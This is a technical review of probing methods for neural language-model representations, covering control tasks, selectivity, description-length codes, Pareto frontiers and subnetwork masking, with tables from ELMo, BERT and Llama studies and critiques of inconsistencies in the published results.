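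| Restriction | Default | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, or hidden units in an MLP | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 (tagging); 5, 10, 50, 100 (edges) |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Maximum gradient steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

Cutting the training data is based on the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of unrelated labels, though it does not shrink the probe family.

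Hewitt and Liang then hand-picked one setting for each probe that had both high accuracy and high selectivity. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity, which is the difference between the two. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout 0.4 | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
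| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

With default settings, MLP-1 beats the linear probe at tagging by 0.1 points, or about 40 of the 40,117 words in the development set. Its accuracy on the control task is 21.6 points higher, so the small gain in tagging is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

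For tagging, the hand-picked setting is a cap on rank or hidden units, which, as intended, lowers accuracy much more on the control task than on the real one. The linear probe loses 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control task, and MLP-1 loses 0.1 and 12.2. A linear probe of rank 10 still assigns 64 percent of words their random control label. A probe can score well on the control task by memorising just a few hundred very common words, which make up more than half of ordinary English text.

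Probes that predict dependency edges are harder to restrict without losing accuracy. The most accurate ones are MLPs, and weight decay of 0.1 lowers MLP-1's accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points while raising its selectivity by 6.9. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe misses some of the syntactic information in ELMo, so a researcher may sometimes prefer an MLP despite its lower selectivity.

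Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on edges. Early stopping made the MLPs more selective on edges but did little for tagging. Weight decay could work well, but only at some strengths, and nothing indicated in advance which ones. No method worked over a broad range of settings.

### Errors in the published account

The paper's text and table differ in several places. The text lists a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for the default MLP-2 edge probe, but in the table those are the figures for dropout, and the default figures are 6.6 and 1.9. A later comparison in the same paper lists 6.7 for the bilinear probe with default settings, so the table is almost certainly right.

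Hewitt and Liang also state that the hand-picked settings were considerably more selective than dropout "in all cases". But the bilinear probe's selectivity was higher with dropout (16.7) than with the hand-picked setting (7.9). The ACL Anthology lists no correction to the paper.

The paper is often cited for the view that dropout does not make probes selective. In the abstract, that claim covers only MLPs, and the table supports it for tagging, where dropout lowers selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for MLP-1 and from 4.2 to 3.4 for MLP-2. But dropout raises the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8, and it helps the bilinear probe most, lowering control accuracy by 8.7 points and raising real accuracy by 1.4. This difference between the MLPs and the other probes fits the mathematics, in which dropout barely restricts a wide hidden layer.

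The hand-picked bilinear probe, with weight decay of 0.01, is a poor example of preventing memorisation. Its control accuracy is 0.7 points higher than the default probe's, so its selectivity improves only because its accuracy on the real task is 2.0 points higher.

The reported size of the hand-picked tagging MLPs is also inconsistent, with 10 hidden units in the table's caption and 45 in the text. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the MLPs with the same data and an extended version of the original code, and their results point to 45. Their MLP-1 reached a control accuracy of 86.4 percent with 100 hidden units and 82.0 percent with 50. Since halving the layer lowered accuracy by over 4 points, a probe with only 10 units should score well below the 80.6 percent in the table.

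With 45 hidden units, MLP-1 has 48,105 weights, close to the 46,080 in a full linear probe's matrix, but its control accuracy is still 9.4 points higher than the default linear probe's. This suggests that the nonlinear step makes memorising easier, and that the number of weights explains little of the difference between these two probes.

### Why better generalisation can lower selectivity

A memorised label is also correct on new sentences that contain the same word, as with the look-up probe in the five-word example. A method that improves generalisation can therefore also improve control accuracy.

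Dropout improved the tagging MLPs' accuracy on both the real and control tasks but lowered their selectivity, because control accuracy rose more. For MLP-1, real accuracy rose from 97.3 to 97.5 percent and control accuracy from 92.8 to 93.4 percent.

A probe can also mix memorisation with real structure. In a companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt imagines a language with three parts of speech and a network that distinguishes only two groups of words. If the representation also identifies each word, the probe can use the network's two groups and memorise the remaining distinction word by word. A reader could then wrongly conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network separates all three.

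Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part-of-speech tagging and inspected their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the treebank marks "rental" as an adjective. But they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank marks it as singular, and the linear probes made this mistake much less often.

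Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs picked up separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and combined them into a category that the network itself may not represent. Inspecting errors cannot confirm this hypothesis. The adjectives show that the same flexibility also helps a probe make correct distinctions.

### A larger sweep on multilingual BERT

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, repeated the sweep with over 10,000 combinations of settings. They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, and averaged each result over four random seeds. They also probed FastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context.

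They scored every probe on selectivity and information gain. Information gain, which Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, is how much the probe's loss rises when random vectors replace the real representations and the real labels are kept.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two measures are nearly equivalent if both use cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If $p$ is the true distribution of tags given the representation and $q$ is the probe's prediction, the loss is

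$$H(p,q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is the extra loss from the probe's imperfect fit. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation, a well-fitted probe or both, which is the ambiguity that Hewitt and Liang described. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

$$I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{constant},$$

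where the subscript $c$ marks the control task. Information gain has the same form, with randomised representations in place of randomised labels.

The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. This is wrong if each word always has the same label, because the representation identifies the word and therefore its label. The error does not affect the choice between probes on the same representation, since the affected term is the same for all of them.

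For a fixed representation, $I(T;R)$ is the same for every probe, so the difference in loss grows when a probe fits the real task better or the control task worse. A large difference is therefore useful for finding probes that memorise little, but the probe with the largest difference does not necessarily give the best estimate of $I(T;R)$. The estimate is best when the two fitting errors cancel.

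On multilingual BERT, a small weight decay of 0.01 worked better than larger values. Smaller probes generally did better, but probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat those with no hidden layer on both measures. Stopping before 24,000 gradient steps, about four passes through the data, could make probes worse, and training much longer brought little improvement. On FastText, probes with fewer weights were not consistently better by any measure.

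This differs from Hewitt and Liang's result on ELMo, where linear probes were the most selective. The cause is unclear because the two experiments used different networks and tag sets, with 45 tags in one and 15 to 17 in the other. Even so, always using a linear probe is not a safe rule for maximising selectivity.

Zhu and Rudzicz report only weak correlations between selectivity and information gain, although they write that the two "highly agree". The Spearman correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two measures rank all probes in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

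They call these values comparable to two strong baselines, the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy for the same kind of control, which were only 0.06 to 0.18. Even measuring the same control task by loss instead of accuracy therefore changes most of the ranking. The two measures support similar rules of thumb about size and weight decay but are not interchangeable for choosing one probe out of thousands.

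### Whether control accuracy measures the probe

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* compares GPT-2 with a copy that has random weights, and its full results show that how much the representation matters varies with the method. Its prompting method places 200 trained vectors in front of the sentence and takes the tag from the network's own next-word prediction. Each cell again gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity for part-of-speech tagging.

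| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 / 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 / 5.48 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 / 69.58 / 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 / 2.18 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 / 48.75 / 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 / 3.08 |

Control accuracy is lower on the random network than on the trained one, by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. On the real task, prompting the random network is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58 percent. *Probing via Prompting* takes this as evidence that the method learns little by itself, despite its high control accuracy on the trained network.

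More recent models show the same dependence on the representation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, on Llama 3 8B. At the embedding layer, accuracy was 91.2 percent and selectivity 4.1 points, which implies a control accuracy of 87.1 percent. A quarter of the way through the network, the same type of probe with the same penalty had an accuracy of 97.1 percent and a control accuracy of only 45.5 percent.

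This is a fair objection to comparing networks by selectivity, but it weakens the sweeps much less. Hewitt and Liang vary the probe on one layer of one network, so a fall in control accuracy there must come from the restriction. They also describe accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation, and never claim that control accuracy measures the probe alone.

The random network also doesn't show whether prompting memorises. The trained vectors influence the computation in GPT-2's layers, so the method can look up arbitrary labels using abilities that the trained network has and a random one lacks. *Probing via Prompting* itself warns that the trained vectors might learn the task, and a control accuracy of 74 percent is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

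Its linear probe reads only GPT-2's last layer, while its MLP probe reads a learned mixture of all twelve layers. The 21-point difference in their control accuracy therefore does not measure the effect of the nonlinear step alone.

### Description length as an alternative score

In the sweeps, selectivity also changes with the probe's settings. Voita and Titov propose replacing accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of random labels should take many bits to transmit.

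They calculate this length in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over weights, and training produces a second distribution $\beta$ that expresses how precisely each weight needs to be known. The total length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{j}\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid h_j)}\Big],$$

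where $w$ stands for the probe's weights, $h_j$ is a representation and $y_j$ its label. Weights that tolerate imprecision cost few bits. The method also removes neurons that do not earn their cost.

The online code never sends any weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels with a fixed number of bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. If $K$ is the number of possible labels and the blocks end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the length is

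$$t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels.

The online code is short when a probe learns the pattern from few examples, so it is linked to restricting the training data, while the variational code corresponds to restricting the size of the probe. Voita and Titov see both restrictions as indirect ways of measuring how strong the pattern is.

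They tested ten MLP settings on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. The results below are for MLP-1 on ELMo's first contextual layer, with code lengths in kilobits. For comparison, a code that ignores the representations and gives every tag the same number of bits takes about 5,100 kilobits.

| Hidden units | Real / control accuracy | Selectivity | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
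|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 / 92.7 | 5.0 | 82 / 468 | 88 / 477 |
| 500 | 97.5 / 91.6 | 5.9 | 82 / 468 | 88 / 516 |
| 250 | 97.5 / 89.9 | 7.6 | 82 / 473 | 87 / 574 |
| 100 | 97.6 / 86.4 | 11.2 | 82 / 525 | 87 / 683 |
| 50 | 97.6 / 82.0 | 15.6 | 82 / 648 | 90 / 790 |

Selectivity triples as the hidden layer shrinks, while the code length for the real tags hardly changes. The widest probe appears unselective when judged by accuracy, but its code for the control labels is more than five times as long as its code for the real tags. A researcher using description length would have noticed this difference without searching for a good hidden size.

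Voita and Titov describe the results as stable across settings, which holds for the real task's code length and for the order of the two tasks. But when the probe shrinks from 1,000 to 50 hidden units, the control task's code length grows by 38 percent under the variational method and by 66 percent under the online one. The size of the difference between the two code lengths therefore still depends on the probe.

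The advantage of code length over selectivity is clearest on ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context. Control labels depend only on the word, whereas real tags sometimes need context, so control accuracy was higher than real accuracy in eight of the ten settings, which makes selectivity negative. In all ten, the variational code for the control labels was still 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as the code for the real tags.

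The variational method also chooses a probe size automatically. For the first contextual layer, it started with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and kept 55 and 35 units for real tags and 272 and 260 for control labels. The real-task sizes are close to those found by searching in Hewitt and Liang and in Zhu and Rudzicz.

The objection from *Probing via Prompting* also applies to description length. With the same starting probe, the variational code for the control task grew from 267 kilobits on the embeddings to 470 on the first contextual layer and 612 on the second. The code's length also depends on how easily a probe can identify each word from the representation.

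The two codes can also disagree. Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code on the second layer was shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for the trained one. The online code was shorter for the trained network, at 55 kilobits against 65. The codes agreed in most of their other comparisons, so the measure is steadier than accuracy, though not infallible.

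Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, also measured probes in bits, but counted only the bits needed to write down the weights. They probed BERT with an MLP that had a fixed hidden width of 768 units, and varied the rank of its weights from 1 to 768. Accuracy on tagging and dependency parsing dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. At one bit per weight, the most generous of their assumptions, this corresponds to a rank of about 13, close to the rank of 10 at which Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still tagged well.

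Cao and colleagues used no control tasks, but they tested the full-rank MLP on networks with random weights. It reached 86.5 percent on tagging when the network kept BERT's trained word embeddings, compared with 90.3 percent on the trained network. They did not repeat this test at lower ranks, so their sweep shows how far one can compress the probe but not how much memorisation the compression prevents.

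### Language models of 2025 and 2026

No sweep on recent language models appears to match Hewitt and Liang's. Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard baseline. But these studies usually fix one or two probe settings and compare networks, layers or tasks.

The broadest sweep is by Li and Subramani, who probed 25 models in six languages. Linear probes were usually more selective than MLPs with 64 hidden units. For lexemes, the base forms that "walk" and "walked" share, MLPs were often more accurate but less selective. In Turkish, however, MLPs were more selective for several model families.

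These results extend the contrast between linear and MLP probes to much larger networks, but they do not isolate its cause, because the linear probe minimised squared error while the MLP minimised cross-entropy. The linear probe's weight decay was 0.01 on a loss summed over all examples, which is negligible with thousands of words. Since both designs were fixed, the comparison cannot show how a stronger penalty would affect either probe.

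The near-zero selectivity that Li and Subramani report for lexemes also needs careful interpretation. Predicting a word's base form is largely a matter of looking the word up, so the real task closely resembles its control. We would therefore expect low selectivity even from a network that organises its vocabulary well.

Many studies of practical detectors compare probes without a control task. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has read text containing hidden malicious instructions. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Linear probes on single layers averaged 0.964, while MLPs ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. All probes were trained with the same learning rate and for only ten passes through the data, so the MLPs may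 have been poorly tuned. The result is a good reason to deploy the linear probe, but it doesn't measure memorisation.

Recent studies that include controls often change how they assign random labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. It swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs ten times. Control accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent.

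This control is good for detecting leaks in the experimental set-up. It is less informative about capacity, because a probe can't memorise anything from the swapped labels in training that it could reuse on new sequences, so even a probe with enormous capacity should score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control can reveal memorisation because the same words reappear in the test sentences with the same labels.

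The same problem explains why selectivity was higher than the real score for some probes in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which tracks selectivity while language models train. These probes predict statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence occurs in both the training and test data. Their score is $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average. Control scores were negative throughout, so subtracting them increased selectivity.

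For two other tasks, predicting the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every stage of training. The negative sign reflected the tasks' difficulty relative to the control tasks, since both properties depend heavily on context while the control labels depend only on the word. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, and this rise was more useful evidence than the sign.

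Some newer controls target a specific shortcut instead of word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" states along a model's written reasoning. Since a probe could do well from a state's position in the reasoning alone, one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

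Each control probe in that study reused the penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe. This is the right comparison for the researchers' claim because it tests the probe they used. It does not show how well a probe could use position if the penalty were tuned for the control task. A full sweep would need to vary the penalty on both tasks.

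## Layers and models that change places when the probe is restricted

Most probing studies compare layers or networks, for example to find out which layer of BERT encodes grammar best, or whether BERT encodes it better than older word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's sweeps changed the probe on a single layer, so they do not show whether such comparisons hold when the probe or the score changes.

For selectivity, the condition for a change of order follows from the definition. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are a probe's accuracies on the real task for two layers, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ its accuracies on the control task, then the layers' selectivities differ by

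$$S_1 - S_2 = (A_1 - A_2) - (C_1 - C_2).$$

If layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 on the real task but an even larger lead on the control task, layer 2 is more selective. When the real accuracies are nearly equal, a small difference in how easily the probe memorises the control task is enough to reverse which layer is more selective.

### The two layers of ELMo

Several early studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and also measured selectivity. They added a third representation, the output of a recurrent network with random weights that reads ELMo's trained word embeddings. Each cell below gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, with control accuracy calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity.

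| Task and probe | Untrained recurrent network | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |
| Edges, bilinear | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

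With a linear probe, layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points on tagging and by 6.0 points on the control task, so layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang explain this by word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's part of speech. Layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can identify the word more easily, which may explain layer 1's small lead in tagging.

The untrained network strengthens the explanation. Its linear probe tags almost as well as the one on layer 2, and its MLP probe tags slightly better, so tagging accuracy alone does not show that layer 2 learned anything about parts of speech during training. But the linear probe's control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on layer 2 than on the untrained network. Since the probe on layer 2 has poorer access to word identity and still tags as well, Hewitt and Liang infer that it relies on properties that emerged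 during training.

This inference is reasonable but indirect, because selectivity doesn't measure how much of the real accuracy came from memorising. The probes also all had default settings, so the layers changed order because the score changed from accuracy to selectivity. A more direct test would cap the rank on both layers and check whether layer 1 loses its lead on the real labels. Voita and Titov's description lengths support one part of the explanation, since their code for the control labels grew longer from the embeddings to layer 1 and again to layer 2.

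Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with every probe, but their figures for dependency edges show layer 1 ahead with the bilinear probe, 6.7 to 6.2. With that probe, layer 1's accuracy is 5.2 points higher than layer 2's on the real task and 4.7 points higher on the control task. With the MLP, layer 1's lead shrinks to 3.0 points on the real task and grows to 5.4 on the control task, which makes layer 2 more selective. The 0.5-point difference in selectivity with the bilinear probe is small enough to be noise, and the paper gives two different accuracies for the default bilinear probe on layer 1, 89.0 and 89.7 percent.

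### Comparing whole frontiers instead of single probes

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that no single probe gives a fair comparison. Seeking only accuracy leads to building the best possible tagger, which is ordinary language engineering, while a preference for simplicity alone favors representations that merely identify the word. They therefore train many probes of varying complexity on each representation and compare the resulting curves of accuracy against complexity.

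They tested six representations:

- BERT, in its multilingual version, and two later relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which they tested only in English. All three produce vectors that depend on the sentence.
- fastText, whose vectors ignore context.
- "One-hot" vectors, which start with no information except which word is which. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe.
- Random vectors, one for each word, which stay fixed.

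The data came from the Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish treebanks in Universal Dependencies, a collection with a shared annotation scheme. The first two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and arc labelling, in which the probe receives a word and its head and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, representation and task. For fifty of them, they varied the strength of a nuclear-norm penalty from about 0.001 to 8 and included some runs with no penalty. For the other fifty, they capped the rank. They measured a probe's complexity by its nuclear norm in the first group and by its rank in the second.

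They also trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer and dropout of up to 0.5. No natural norm applies across such different designs, so the researchers measured complexity by memorisation. They retrained each design on shuffled labels and recorded its training accuracy. Two occurrences of "love" can receive different tags in this shuffle, so the probe has to memorise individual occurrences, whereas a look-up table of words would be enough in a control task.

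The next step is to plot accuracy against complexity and keep only the Pareto frontier, the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The hypervolume summarises the frontier as the area beneath it. If $a(c)$ is the best accuracy among probes with complexity of at most $c$, the normalised hypervolume is

$$\frac{1}{c_{\max}}\int_0^{c_{\max}} a(c)\,dc.$$

A representation scores close to 1 if even very simple probes are accurate on it. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400.

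The cut-off can change which representation ranks higher, as an invented example shows. On representation X, probes reach 85 percent accuracy at a norm of 20 and never improve. On representation Y, they reach 50 percent at a norm of 20 and 95 percent at a norm of 100. If accuracy below a norm of 20 counts as zero for both, a cut-off at 400 gives X a hypervolume of 0.808 and Y a slightly higher 0.813. A cut-off at 200 puts X ahead, with 0.765 to Y's 0.675. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves.

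### Word vectors that beat BERT

The table gives the hypervolumes for three of the representations. The last three rows belong to the harder parsing task described below.

| Task and complexity measure | Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, nuclear norm | BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| | fastText | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
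| | one-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Tagging, rank | BERT | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | fastText | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | one-hot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Parsing, memorisation | BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| | fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| | one-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Pimentel and colleagues report that, when probe complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors outperform BERT on tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. This can only be true of the two taken together, because one-hot vectors have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages, so their curve can't lie above BERT's everywhere. In English, one-hot vectors do best with the simplest probes and ALBERT does best with the more complex ones.

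The result also depends on how the probe is restricted. With a cap on rank, BERT overtakes fastText in Basque and Finnish and trails it by only 0.01 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues put most of the rank results in an appendix and describe the trend as similar. The curves do have a similar general shape, but this description omits the change of order between BERT and fastText.

Scale is a likely reason, because doubling all the activations halves the nuclear norm that a probe needs but leaves its rank unchanged. BERT and fastText come from different training procedures, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling their vectors to a common scale. Some of fastText's lead may therefore reflect the scale of its vectors. RoBERTa's scores are consistent with this. On English arc labelling, RoBERTa scores 0.79 and BERT 0.87 under the nuclear norm, but both score 0.85 under rank.

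One-hot vectors also have an advantage because training adjusts them along with the probe. The vectors can grow while the probe's weights shrink, and the nuclear norm measures only the weights, so a low norm places no real limit on memorisation. A low rank doesn't limit it much either, since training can arrange the words along a few directions to suit the labels. The good results of one-hot vectors with the simplest probes are therefore weak evidence about grammar in BERT.

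Even so, tagging is a poor task for telling these representations apart. Pimentel and colleagues found that a look-up table of each word's most frequent tag was right for 86 percent of words in Basque and English, 87 percent in Finnish, 83 percent in Turkish and 72 percent in Marathi. On arc labelling, the equivalent table scored only 58 to 68 percent, and BERT matched or beat fastText in every language, whether the probe was restricted by nuclear norm or by rank.

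### Full parsing restores most of the expected order

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tasks, so they turn to full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. Their parser passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for its role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent, and a bilinear layer then scores every pair. They remove the standard parser's recurrent layer, which mixes information between words, so that any knowledge of context must come from the representation. To measure memorisation, they shuffle the heads within each sentence.

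In English, BERT's hypervolume is clearly higher than fastText's, at 0.57 to 0.40. ALBERT ties with BERT, and RoBERTa scores 0.54. BERT also scores higher than fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText is ahead by 0.27 to 0.25. The paper doesn't explain why Marathi differs.

The design of the task partly explains this result. A fastText vector is the same in every sentence, and the simplified parser scores each pair of words from their vectors alone. With fastText vectors, the parser cannot tell two occurrences of the same word apart, so it can only guess which head belongs to which. BERT's vectors include the context needed to distinguish them. Parsing is therefore a good test of whether a representation encodes sentence structure, but BERT's lead provides little evidence about which representation better encodes the grammar of single words.

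A tight enough restriction reverses the ranking of representations even in parsing. When Pimentel and colleagues restricted linear parsing probes with the nuclear norm, the most restricted probes again did best with one-hot vectors. Linear probes also parsed less well than MLPs, so a researcher who used only a very simple probe would miss much of BERT's advantage.

### Masking the network's own weights

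Cao and colleagues search for a part of BERT that already performs the task, rather than adding a small network on top. Their subnetwork probe sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the others at their trained values. Only a small classification head on top learns new weights. This is a probe in a broader sense than usual, because masking changes the representations, which probes normally leave fixed.

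A mask that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the method trains a softened version. Each mask has one trainable number $\theta$. At each training step, the method draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\right)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how sharp the choice is. The second formula stretches the range slightly and clips the ends, so that $Z$ is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The method multiplies each weight by its $Z$, and training then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the average probability that a mask is non-zero.

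Cao and colleagues vary the complexity of their subnetwork probe by having several weights share one mask. They mask 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, which takes 72 bits with one mask per matrix, 55,296 bits with one per neuron, and about 42 million bits with one per weight. The subnetwork probe was more accurate than their rank-limited MLP at every level of complexity on tagging, parsing and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). On tagging and parsing, it was already accurate with 72 bits, far fewer than the MLP needed.

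The bit count favours the subnetwork probe, however, because it leaves out the classification head. The subnetwork probe's head receives all 768 numbers of BERT's final vector, while the MLP probe's head receives only what passes through the rank limit. An ordinary linear probe on unmodified BERT would count as zero bits by the same method. At very small bit counts, the comparison is therefore between an unrestricted head and a severely restricted one, and part of the difference at 72 bits may not be due to masking.

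Cao and colleagues also ran the neuron-level masks and the full-rank MLP on two versions of BERT with random weights, one of which kept the trained word embeddings. They scored tagging by accuracy, parsing by the share of words with the correct head and relation, and named entities by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random except embeddings | Fully random |
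|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

According to the abstract, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the MLP on trained models and less accurate on random ones. But on tagging, it is more accurate on all three networks, including the fully random one. Its accuracy falls furthest below the MLP's on named entities in the fully random network, where it scores 22 points lower.

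Both probes rank the three networks in the same order on every task, but the gaps between the networks differ. On parsing, trained BERT leads the version with random upper layers by 22.6 points with the MLP probe and by 32.6 with the subnetwork probe. On tagging, where the word embeddings already account for most of the accuracy, the lead is only 3.7 and 5.9 points.

The masks can also be used to rank layers without training a separate probe for each one. Cao and colleagues pruned as much of the network as they could while staying within 10 percent of the accuracy of full retraining, then counted the surviving weights in each layer. The weights for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher up and those for named entities higher still. In the network with random upper layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly. Ian Tenney and colleagues had found the same order in 2019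 with classifiers trained on BERT's layers, so the order holds across two very different methods.

### From BERT to Llama

ELMo is small by current standards, but the same reversal is common in newer networks. Li and Subramani report English results at five depths in 20 models, from BERT to Llama 3 8B. With linear probes for inflection, the most accurate depth is also the most selective in only one model, GPT-2 Large. The table shows accuracy and selectivity for that model and three others.

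| Model | Embeddings | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 93.4 / 34.8 | 97.1 / 48.6 | 97.7 / 55.6 | 96.6 / 59.6 | 95.1 / 60.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 92.7 / 32.4 | 97.0 / 48.9 | 97.1 / 56.3 | 94.6 / 55.0 | 91.2 / 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.6 / 13.1 | 97.4 / 46.6 | 96.3 / 56.5 | 97.2 / 46.4 | 94.8 / 51.2 |
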